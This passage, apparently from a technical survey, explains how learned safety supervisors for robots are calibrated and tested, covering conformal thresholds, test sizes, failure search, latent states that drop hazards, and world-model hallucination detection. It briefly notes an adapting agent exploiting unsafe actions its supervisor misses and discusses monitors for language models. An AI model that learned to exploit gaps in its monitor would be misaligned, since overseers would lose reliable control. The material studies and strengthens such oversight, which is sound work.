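An agent that keeps learning can also break exchangeability by finding unsafe actions that its supervisor misses, as Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent did. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) considers a monitor that shares its scores with a model that keeps adapting. Successive scores can depend on one another, and the adaptation can strengthen that dependence, so exchangeability can fail even if the outside world doesn't change.

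If the operator knows how the mix of situations has changed, reweighting the calibration examples can help. Suppose wet floors account for 10% of the calibration hazards but 50% of the new ones. Each wet-floor example then gets a weight of 5, and each dry-floor example gets a weight of 0.56. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that this restores the guarantee only if the ratios are known or accurately estimated. Reweighting can't help if the calibration records contain no wet floors. The operator can instead recalibrate with the new policy and the supervisor both running, which requires at least 49 new unsafe actions for a 2% target.

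### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop exchangeability and adjust the threshold after every outcome. For a supervisor, let δ_t be the miss rate used to set the threshold for the t-th unsafe action, and let m_t be 1 if the supervisor misses that action and 0 if it refuses it. The update is

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − m_t),

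where δ is still the target and γ sets the size of the steps. With δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers δ_t by 0.0049 and a correct refusal raises it by 0.0001. Given the 199 calibration scores from before, each miss lowers k by one. After four misses in a row, k is zero and the supervisor refuses everything until it has refused 46 more unsafe actions.

Adding up the updates gives the guarantee. After T unsafe actions,

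δ_{T+1} = δ_1 + γ(Tδ − number of misses).

When δ_t is below 0, the supervisor refuses everything and cannot miss, so δ_t rises again. When it is above 1, the supervisor accepts everything and δ_t falls at the next unsafe action. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the number of misses cannot drift far from Tδ. The observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(δ_1, 1 − δ_1) + γ) / (γT).

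With the values above and δ_1 = 0.02, this bound is 197/T. It falls to one percentage point after 19,700 unsafe actions. After 1,970, it still allows a miss rate of 12%. The bound holds for any sequence of events, including one chosen by an opponent, and Gibbs and Candès argue that it is close to the best possible without further assumptions.

They tested this on stock prices, predicting daily volatility with intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On four stocks where fixed intervals clearly failed, for example during the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive intervals kept their coverage close to 90%. A forecaster who misses one day's volatility does little harm and can try again the next day, but a supervisor learns from a miss only after an unsafe action has gone ahead, perhaps causing a crash.

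The long-run average also allows a run of misses followed by a long period of refusing everything, which would be unacceptable for most machines. As *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) points out, the update tracks the target rate rather than just keeping errors below it. A supervisor that has caught every unsafe action for months will keep loosening its threshold until it misses some. The operator can prevent this by capping δ_t at its starting value. The miss rate can then stay below the target, but the supervisor refuses more safe actions.

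Adapting the threshold can also hide a change that operators should investigate. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports that online conformal prediction readjusts its threshold during a harmful shift, so its output does not reveal the shift. Operators should therefore record the threshold and raise an alarm if it keeps moving in one direction.

### How many unsafe actions a test needs

A calibrated threshold must still be tested on unsafe actions that were not used in training or calibration. If the supervisor's true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n independent unsafe actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 4.8%. If the supervisor catches all 59, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. The table gives the number of unsafe actions needed for this and stricter claims.

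| Claimed miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of unsafe actions in the test before running it. A tester who adds cases after every miss until the result looks good will eventually pass many supervisors that should fail. Only unsafe actions count toward the number, so if one proposed action in 100 is unsafe, a test that needs 299 unsafe actions requires about 30,000 proposed actions.

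A low miss rate may still allow too many violations. If the supervisor misses 2% of unsafe actions and the agent makes 50 independent unsafe proposals, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. At a miss rate of 0.1%, it is still 5%. The number of unsafe proposals therefore matters as much as the miss rate, so an agent that makes fewer of them can reduce violations even if the supervisor stays the same.

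### Dividing the data by incident and by type of hazard

The figures in the table assume independent cases, but logged records are rarely independent. A cart that records its state ten times a second may produce 25 nearly identical unsafe records from a single crash. If the tester splits the records at random into training and test sets, most test records will have a near-copy in the training set, and even a supervisor that only memorises will score well. All records from one incident should therefore go into the same set. Luo and colleagues went further and took only one vehicle path from each driving scene.

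Records from the same incident can still be correlated when incidents are kept together. Suppose a test contains 300 unsafe actions from 12 crashes, 25 from each, and the correlation between outcomes within a crash is 0.5. By a standard formula from survey statistics, these are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 24 × 0.5), or about 23, independent actions. Even if the supervisor caught all 300, the test would only support a miss rate below about 12%.

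A test on new incidents measures performance only on familiar kinds of hazard. To estimate the miss rate on an unfamiliar kind, the tester can exclude a whole type, such as every wet-floor crash, from training and calibration and then test on it. Repeating this for each type gives a range of miss rates, and the highest is a better guide to a new hazard than the average. Even the highest may be too low, because a new hazard may resemble the records less than any of the excluded types did.

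### Searching for failures

Random testing can miss rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training used.

They searched for failures instead. Earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often, so the researchers used records from those versions to train a neural network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. They then drew many starting conditions, ran the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. For the median agent, the search needed 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated racing car, it needed 5 episodes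 to find a crash, compared with 1,000. Replaying the conditions of earlier failures was less reliable, because an agent may have learned to handle those cases and still fail in similar ones.

A search deliberately favors conditions that cause failures, so the share of its episodes that fail overstates the failure rate in use. To correct for this, each failure is given less weight the more the search favored its starting condition. If the search tries wet floors ten times as often as they occur in use, each crash there counts as a tenth of a crash. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, at 95% confidence, from 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

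The same approach could test a supervisor, using misses by its earlier, weaker versions as examples. The researchers acknowledge that this is insufficient if the final version's failures look nothing like the earlier ones, so a search that finds no misses is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Outcomes that refusals hide

Once the supervisor is in service, if it refuses to let the cart coast and the cart brakes instead, nobody sees whether coasting would have caused a crash. This removes part of the evidence needed to measure the miss rate, which is the number of misses divided by the number of all unsafe proposals, including those correctly refused.

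Suppose the supervisor refuses 300 of 10,000 proposals, and three of the accepted ones lead to crashes. The miss rate is 3/303, or about 1%, if all 300 refused actions were unsafe, but 3/15, or 20%, if only 12 were. The operating log is the same in both cases. There may also be more than three misses, because an accepted unsafe action sometimes ends well by luck, as when a worker opened the door in front of the cart.

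The operator can recover some of the unobserved outcomes of refused actions by simulating each action followed by the backup policy, the same method used to label old logs. Running this check on accepted actions reveals those that were unsafe but happened not to lead to a violation. The supervisor's own world model is a poor simulator here because it would repeat the errors that caused the missed violations.

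Human reviewers can also examine a sample of refusals, but the sample must be random. If a reviewer checks 30 of the 300 refusals and judges 18 unsafe, then about 180 of the 300 were unsafe. With 3 missed violations, the miss rate is about 3/183, or 1.6%. The random choice of 30 cases alone makes this estimate uncertain, with a range of about 1.3% to 2.4%. Reviewing only the most suspicious cases would overstate how many refusals were justified and make the miss rate look too low.

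Adaptive conformal inference has the same difficulty, because its update requires the operator to know which refused actions were unsafe. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study a related problem in document search, where users can confirm the right document only if the system shows it to them. Their method assumes the cases are independent and come from a fixed distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) removes that assumption.

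Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, consider a system that gets no feedback on its own decisions. Their example is a lightweight monitor for a language model that can either judge an input itself or send it to a human or a stronger model. Their algorithm sends a small random share of inputs and uses the answers to estimate how every possible threshold would have performed. If it sends 1% of inputs, each answer counts as 100 cases, so the estimates are correct on average even for thresholds that were never used.

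The share of inputs that must be reviewed shrinks as the system runs longer. For T inputs it is T^(−1/3), so 1,000 inputs require 100 reviews and a million require 10,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that the expected share of correct decisions then falls short of the chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate, even if an opponent has fixed the inputs in advance. But a decision counts as correct if the monitor's set of possible labels contains the true one, and the average covers safe and unsafe inputs together. If 1% of inputs are unsafe, a monitor can be correct on 98% of all inputs and still miss every unsafe one. A supervisor needs the same calculation for unsafe actions alone, and if 1% of actions are unsafe, 10,000 random reviews would find only about 100 of them.

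## Checking whether the model's representation contains the hazard

Conformal calibration sets the threshold for a danger score, but it can't add information that the score lacks. A supervisor built on a world model receives only a latent state as input. If the encoder represents a safe situation and an unsafe one with the same latent state, the supervisor has to treat them alike.

### Two situations with one latent state

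Suppose the cart's encoder keeps the distance and speed but drops the sheen of a wet floor. Coasting at 7 m and 4 m/s is safe on a dry floor and unsafe on a wet one, but the latent state z and the action u are the same in both cases, so the score s(z, u) is the same. The supervisor therefore accepts coasting on both floors if its threshold is above this score, and refuses it on both otherwise.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that this applies to every supervisor that decides using only the latent state and the action. A better classifier, a safety value or a monitor of the model's errors would also be wrong in one of the two cases.

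Whether the calibrated supervisor accepts or refuses both actions depends on how common such cases are in the calibration data. The supervisor can miss all of them and still meet a 2% target if they make up less than 2% of all unsafe actions, but not if they make up more.

### Lost by the sensors or lost by the encoder

Information about the hazard can be lost in the sensors or in the encoder. If two situations produce identical sensor readings, every encoder gives them the same latent state. Distinguishing them requires another sensor or a longer history of readings. For example, the way the cart slowed when it last braked may reveal a wet floor that the camera can't show. If the readings differ but the latent states don't, the encoder has discarded the difference, and a better encoder can keep it.

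A model can predict its latent states accurately even when they omit the hazard. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies encoders trained to make the next latent state predictable, with a second objective that keeps the latent states spread out. Its example system has two parts. One grows without limit unless a controller corrects it, and the other settles down on its own and is unaffected by the first. An encoder that keeps only the second part can predict its next latent state perfectly and also satisfy the second objective. Training has then reached its optimum, but no controller that uses these latent states can stabilise the system.

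Encoders can also keep irrelevant information. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues report in *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) that models of this type are sensitive to background changes that have nothing to do with the task.

To remedy the lost instability, Toso and colleagues train the model to reconstruct the actions taken between two latent states. For linear systems, they prove that perfect reconstruction preserves everything the actions can influence within the chosen number of steps. The proof does not cover an obstacle that the robot can't move.

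### Hazards that the camera does not show

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when the sensors don't capture the hazard. In their first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the violation was heating the wax above 72 °C. A colour camera can show melted wax but not temperature. They trained one latent safety filter on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, and ran each 20 times. The filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

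The colour-only supervisor often intervened, but its learned backup policy left the pan on the hotplate. A simulated vehicle on a hot surface shows how this can happen. The colour images showed overheating only after the vehicle had left the hot area, so the backup policy learned to stop inside that area, where the vehicle overheated but the images never showed a violation.

The second experiment tested a hazard that becomes visible only when it is too late to avoid. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains was a violation. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

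Kim and colleagues propose a test for each problem. To find out whether the current readings reveal a violation, they train a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output and estimate what fraction of the uncertainty about the safety label the output removes. A score of 0 means the output gives no information about the label, and 1 means it fully determines the label. For the wax, colour images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. The gap in accuracy was much smaller, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared.

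For the rice, colour images scored 0.96 because a spill is easy to see once it has happened, so this test can't show whether the model will predict the spill. The second test runs the model 16 steps ahead without new observations and compares the predicted labels with the real ones. The two rice models were about equally accurate overall, but where they disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

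For the wax, the researchers also tried to make the colour camera sufficient on its own by training a model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its supervisor lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the encoder's output still revealed little about the current temperature, with a score of 0.15. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not how close the danger was. The supervisor therefore intervened earlier than the one with infrared, and at much more variable temperatures.

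For the rice, Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills, with a target miss rate of 12%. The colour-only supervisor had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill risk of 2% or more, compared with 24% for the one with touch. Both let the robot pour from a full bottle in 14% of trials, but calibrating without touch information led to more needless refusals. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the colour-only supervisor allowed it in 18% of trials and the one with touch in 60%.

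Both remedies depended on the researchers knowing what was missing. They had chosen the hazards themselves and had a sensor that could detect each one. They acknowledge that such gaps are harder to find in more complex environments.

### A block that the encoder discards

In the maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues, a planner steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze. The hazard is a block that occupies one of seven cells at random in each episode. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity along with two successive camera images, and only the images show the block.

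Each action consists of five pushes, and the backup policy brakes the ball. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows. The researchers recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions, of which 16.8% were unsafe, and compared three latent states:

- The planner's latent state comes from a world model trained without safety labels. It has 192 numbers.
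- The jointly trained latent state comes from the same kind of model, with the prediction of safety labels added to its training.
- The safety encoder is a separate network trained only for safety, on the labels and the braking time. It produces 20 numbers and leaves the planner's world model unchanged.

They trained the same small classifier on each latent state and calibrated it to miss 2% of unsafe actions.

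### Measuring the overlap

To compare the latent states themselves, the researchers measure the overlap between safe and unsafe actions. Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so the researchers group similar latent states into 100 clusters and sort the actions into 9 bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell, and the overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

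Suppose one cell holds 40 safe actions and 2 unsafe ones, a second holds 50 safe ones, and a third holds 10 safe and 30 unsafe. Of the 100 safe actions, 50 share a cell with an unsafe one, so the overlap is 50%.

The overlap is also the smallest share of safe actions that a supervisor can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and catches every unsafe action in the data. Such a supervisor has to refuse every cell that contains an unsafe action, including all the safe actions in that cell. The safe actions in these cells make up the overlap, so the supervisor refuses at least that share. It refuses exactly that share if it allows every other cell.

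The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With 200 clusters instead of 100, it fell from about 96% to 85% for the planner's latent state and from 45% to 37% for the safety encoder. If every cell held a single action, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing latent states on the same data with the same number of cells. A high overlap also doesn't prove that the encoder has discarded the hazard. The clusters may follow other differences among the 192 numbers, and a classifier that reads all of them could still separate the actions within a cell.

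### Testing with paired scenes

A more direct test changes the hazard and nothing else. The following steps generalise the procedure that Mootz and colleagues used:

1. Choose a hazard and one feature that decides whether an action is safe, such as the block's position.
2. Sample many starting states and actions near the hazard. Simulate each action, followed by the backup policy, with the block in one position and then in another.
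3. Keep the pairs in which the backup could prevent a violation from both starting states, but the action is unsafe in one scene and safe in the other.
4. Produce the observations for both scenes, including any earlier images the encoder uses. Everything except the block must match, including the ball's motion.
5. Encode both scenes and measure the distance between their latent states. Divide it by the typical distance between scenes from different pairs.
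6. Run the calibrated supervisor on both scenes. Count the pairs in which it refuses the unsafe action and accepts the safe one, those in which it refuses both, and those in which it accepts both.

If the observations in a pair are identical, the sensors did not capture the feature. If the observations differ but the latent states are almost the same, the encoder has discarded it. If the latent states are clearly different and the supervisor still makes the same decision for both, the classifier or its threshold is the more likely cause. The test covers only hazards that someone has thought of, but it needs no access to the encoder's internals.

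Mootz and colleagues drew 600 pairs from 1,794 candidates. For the planner's latent state, the median distance between the two scenes in a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between scenes from different pairs. Its supervisor refused both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116. For the safety encoder, the same ratio was 0.88, so moving the block changed the latent state almost as much as switching to an unrelated scene.

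| Result | Planner's latent state | Jointly trained | Safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

All three supervisors met the 2% target within sampling error, but two of them missed more than a tenth of the unsafe actions caused by the block. Most unsafe actions involved the walls, which never move, so the failure barely affected the average. The safety encoder caught most of the block hazards and refused about half as many safe actions.

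Some of the needless refusals come from the classifier rather than from missing information. Given the exact positions of the ball and the block, the same classifier still refused 25.9% of safe actions. The safety encoder's advantage also depends on the permitted miss rate. At 20%, all three refused only about 4% of safe actions.

### Running the planner in the maze

The researchers then let the planner choose the actions in 150 episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of these, and the first two columns below cover only those 109. An episode counts as stopped if the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions.

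| Supervisor | Goal reached | Stopped | Touched a wall | Touched the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact positions | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without supervision and had far fewer contacts. But it touched a wall in 6% of episodes, more than with either of the other encoders. One likely reason is that the supervisors using those encoders stopped the ball in most episodes, which left it fewer chances to hit anything. The difference between 3% and 1% in block contacts is only a few episodes. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because here the safety encoder used the classifier it was trained with, while the others used the one from the earlier tests.

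The study covers one simulated maze and one world model, with only one training run each for the planner's version and the jointly trained version. Joint training might have worked better with a different weight on the safety labels. The world model isn't trained to reconstruct its images, as Dreamer is, so a Dreamer model might have kept the block in its representation. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% guarantee doesn't extend to actions a planner proposes.

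### Safety margins for an imperfect latent state

If the encoder cannot be replaced, a larger safety margin may compensate for the information it loses. The theory requires two margins, one for errors in the latent dynamics and one for differences between situations that share a latent state.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derive the first for a barrier function φ on the latent state. Here φ is positive inside the permitted region. The controller lets φ fall no faster than αφ per second, so the system has to slow down as it approaches the boundary. Suppose the real latent state moves at a rate that differs from the model's prediction by at most γ, and φ has the Lipschitz constant L. The error can then make φ fall faster by up to Lγ:

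rate of change of φ ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

When φ drops to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero and φ cannot fall further. The supervisor therefore needs a margin of Lγ/α.

Lutkus and colleagues simulate two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The latent state contains the vehicles' relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. With L = 1, γ = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the supervisor enforces a minimum distance of 5 units. The vehicles stayed far enough apart even when the disturbance constantly pushed them together. A larger α would shrink the margin but require faster wheels.

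This encoder keeps the distance between the vehicles, which is all that safety depends on. For encoders that lose something relevant, Lutkus and colleagues count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe situation shares it. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, turn this rule into a second margin, the fiber defect. A fiber is the set of all situations that share a latent state. The defect is the largest drop in true safety from a chosen reference situation to any other situation in the same fiber that the system can reach. If the barrier function never overstates the safety of the reference situations, true safety never falls below

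−(Lγ/α + D),

where D is the largest defect of any fiber. The supervisor has to add both terms to its margin and check that the controller can still enforce the stricter limit.

For the cart whose encoder drops the floor's sheen, safety is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With the dry floor as the reference, the defect is the extra stopping distance on a wet floor, which is 4 m at 4 m/s and 16 m at 8 m/s. A supervisor that adds the defect as a margin treats every floor as wet. If some floors had no grip, the defect would be infinite and no margin would be enough.

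The defect can also grow over time. In one example, a cart balances a pole on a 4 m track, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed. Without friction, the pole moves the same way wherever the cart is, so the latent model can be perfectly accurate. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with identical latent states throughout. In one, the cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and in the other it left at the opposite end after 9 seconds. No monitor of the latent states and actions could have warned of either, and no margin is large enough, because the cart can move arbitrarily far without changing the latent state. If the quantity missing from the latent state settles by itself, however, the defect stays finite.

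The researchers also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole. They trained half of these so that the cart's position could be recovered from the latent state. This reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at the ends. The error of the latent dynamics was slightly higher on average for these encoders, so a designer who compared only prediction errors would have had no reason to prefer them. After both margins were subtracted, the estimated bound still indicated safety on some stretch of track for 29 of these 30 encoders. It did so for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that the researchers could evaluate, although all 29 kept the cart on the track in the tests.

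These estimates require the true state of the system, which is rarely available for a robot that works from camera images. Computing the overlap requires only recorded actions with safety labels, but the overlap only compares encoders and does not provide a margin.

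## Detecting when the world model predicts the wrong future

The model can predict the wrong future even if the latent state contains the hazard. On ice, as on the wet floor, the cart needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s, instead of the 4 m it needs on a dry floor. A world model that learned only from dry floors still predicts that the cart can coast from 7 m to 5 m from the wall and then stop safely, so the supervisor accepts the action and the cart hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s.

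A camera that shows the ice clearly would not have helped, because no recording connects ice with weak brakes.

### How an optimistic prediction reaches the safety value

A latent safety filter learns its safety value from the world model's predictions alone. The safety Bellman equation sets each state's value to the lower of its own margin and the value of the best predicted next state. For a cart approaching a wall, the margin can be the distance to the wall. On a dry floor, a cart that brakes from 5 m passes through 3.25, 2 and 1.25 m and stops 1 m from the wall, so the state at 5 m gets a value of 1. The model wrongly predicts the same positions on ice, so the state at 5 m gets a value of 1 there too. Further training does not correct this value because it uses no new data from the real cart.

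Optimistic errors also do more damage than pessimistic ones. Suppose a state is unrecoverable, the backup policy can choose among ten actions, and for each action the model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly predicting an escape. The chance that at least one action seems to lead to safety is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Because the equation takes the maximum over actions, that action determines the state's value, and the backup policy learns to choose it. If the model instead wrongly predicts failure for a safe action, the value is unaffected as long as another action looks equally good.

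An agent that learns inside the model has the same tendency. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training a policy to maximise predicted return steers it towards actions whose return the model overestimates. Even a small error can therefore do serious harm once the policy has learned to rely on it.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. In the training data, the car never entered one of the two forbidden regions. When the world model predicted the result of driving into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe position outside it. A safety value trained on such predictions would rate driving into the region as safe.

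### Where learned models go wrong

Researchers call a prediction that looks plausible but is false a hallucination. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on about 20 million video frames from 200 simulated tasks. They found three kinds of hallucination, each of which would affect a supervisor differently:

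- The encoder and decoder can replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. The model might show the right positions for an agent and its goal in a new maze, but with the walls of a maze from the training data. A supervisor would then check for collisions with the wrong walls.
- The model can ignore the action and predict much the same future whatever the agent does. A supervisor would then have no basis for accepting braking and refusing coasting.
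- Over several steps, the prediction can come to include impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong.

Hansen and Wang attribute all three to gaps in the training data, and they propose three warning signals that need no labels or extra training. The first decodes the predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again, and measures how much the latent state has changed. Their model refines each prediction in several passes, and the second signal measures how much the prediction still changes in the later passes. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. They divide each signal by the usual amount of motion in the task, because fast scenes raise all three signals.

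On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with prediction quality, in the expected direction. The signals were also tested on identifying predictions that are no better than repeating the last frame, and scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the amount of motion alone scored 0.93, so most of this success may come from recognising fast scenes. The signals had a clearer advantage in detecting ignored actions, where they scored 0.87 to 0.89 and motion scored 0.80. The sequences came from 200 tasks, whereas a supervisor has to pick out the bad moments within one task, which may be harder than telling hard tasks from easy ones.

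If the model predicts badly because data is missing, the remedy is to collect that data. Hansen and Wang used the first signal to choose where to explore in ten new tasks and recorded 50 runs in each. Retraining on these runs raised the score of a planner that used the model from 0.28 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from experts or people raised it to 0.36, and data from random actions lowered it to 0.23. Each score comes from only three episodes per task. All the tasks were simulated, and a real robot that seeks out situations its model predicts badly may have an accident.

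### Disagreement among several models

A common way to detect missing data is to train several models on the same recordings, starting from different random weights. The models learn similar predictions where they have plenty of data, but tend to differ elsewhere. The simplest measure of disagreement is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. If three models predict that the cart will stop 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 m from the wall, the disagreement is 0.007 m². If they predict −1, 1 and 3 m, the mean is the same but the disagreement is 2.7 m².

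Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, builds this signal into the safety value. Each model predicts a probability distribution instead of a single latent state. UNISafe measures disagreement as the uncertainty of the mixture of these distributions minus their average uncertainty. This difference is zero when every model predicts the same wide distribution because the outcome is random, and large when each model predicts a narrow distribution around a different outcome.

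Let u be the disagreement about the step that led to a state, ε the highest level allowed, and κ a positive scaling factor. UNISafe replaces the safety margin ℓ with

min{ ℓ, κ(ε − u) }.

The new margin is negative if the state is a violation or if the models disagree too much. The Bellman equation then works as before, so the supervisor blocks actions that would make a violation or excessive disagreement unavoidable. The backup policy learns to steer back towards situations where the models agree.

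The researchers set ε by conformal calibration on held-out runs that resemble the training data. This limits how often the supervisor flags a familiar run as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a bad prediction, because calibrating for that would require examples of bad predictions.

In a first test, UNISafe learned from 1,000 runs of a simulated car that never entered the forbidden region. It still recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states. A variant that checked only whether the predicted latent state was familiar recognised 56%. As with the jumping car, a false prediction can be an ordinary state, so the signal has to assess the step that led to it.

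In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top one stayed on the bottom one. Each supervisor watched the same agent from 1,000 starting positions:

| Supervisor | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Safety value alone | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| World model trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
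| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the safety value alone, but left more attempts unfinished and overrode the agent five times as often. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures but far more unfinished attempts, because it also avoids steps whose outcomes are merely random. The researchers also used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded Jenga sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the safety value alone.

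A simpler kind of monitor learns what normal operation looks like and treats everything else as a failure, so it needs no examples of failures to learn from. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. The researchers train a world model on images compressed by a large pretrained vision model, and its uncertainty is low in normal operation and high when something is going wrong. This monitor only raises an alarm, so something else has to decide what the robot should do next. In Seo and colleagues' test, a supervisor that learned only from successes (the row for successful runs) failed in 28% of runs, barely fewer than the safety value alone.

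### When all the models make the same mistake

Several models trained only on dry floors will all predict that the cart stops 1 m from the wall. On ice they are all wrong by the same amount, so their disagreement is zero. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be biased even in situations that count as familiar.

Disagreement can also disappear during a simulated run. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the kind of world model used in Dreamer on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. They measured how much five models disagreed when predicting each next latent state. To find the real error, they trained a decoder to read the body's position from the latent state, let the world model imagine 50 steps, and replayed the same actions in the simulator.

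From familiar starting states, disagreement between the models stayed low while the position error grew. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the same low level, and the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues think that the imagined run drifts towards latent states that were common in training, where the models agree again. They describe the evidence for this drift as qualitative, since it comes from looking at plots of a few runs. By contrast, when a model predicted positions and speeds directly, its long predictions became unstable and its disagreement rose with the error.

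The imagined runs also systematically overestimated the reward, whereas predictions corrected by a new observation at every step were accurate. Berger and colleagues did not test safety values, but if most of the training data is safe, the same drift would carry an imagined run from a dangerous state into a safe one and make the safety value too high.

UNISafe has some protection against this, because its safety value depends on the worst moment of the imagined run. One step with high disagreement is enough to trigger the protection, even if the models agree on everything after it. The protection fails if disagreement never exceeds the threshold at any step, which can happen when many small errors add up.

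*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar limit with a different family of models. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.03 when they were random. This is a problem for a supervisor because it matters most when an agent proposes something unusual. Combining disagreement with closeness to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

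### Inconsistency in the safety value

A supervisor can also check its earlier judgements against what happened next. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, call their version ACoFi. Before each action, the supervisor computes Q, the learned safety value of taking that action. After the action, it encodes the new observation and computes R, the value that the Bellman equation gives with the observed next state. The score is

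max(Q − R, 0),

which is how far the supervisor overestimated the safety of the action. From its past scores, it takes a high quantile q as an allowance for further overestimates. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts q after every step. The supervisor accepts the next action if

Q ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ,

where ε is a small fixed threshold, ℓ the present safety margin and γ the discount. With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1, ℓ = 2 and q = 0.5, the action needs a value of at least 0.64.

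The signal works for the cart once it brakes on ice. The learned value of braking at 5 m is 1. Half a second later, the cart is about 3.13 m from the wall and moving at 3.5 m/s, a state from which dry brakes would leave 0.06 m to spare. Ignoring the discount, the score is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. But the score stays at zero whenever the learned value of the actual state is at least as high as that of the expected one, so a large model error can go undetected if the value function is wrong about the new state.

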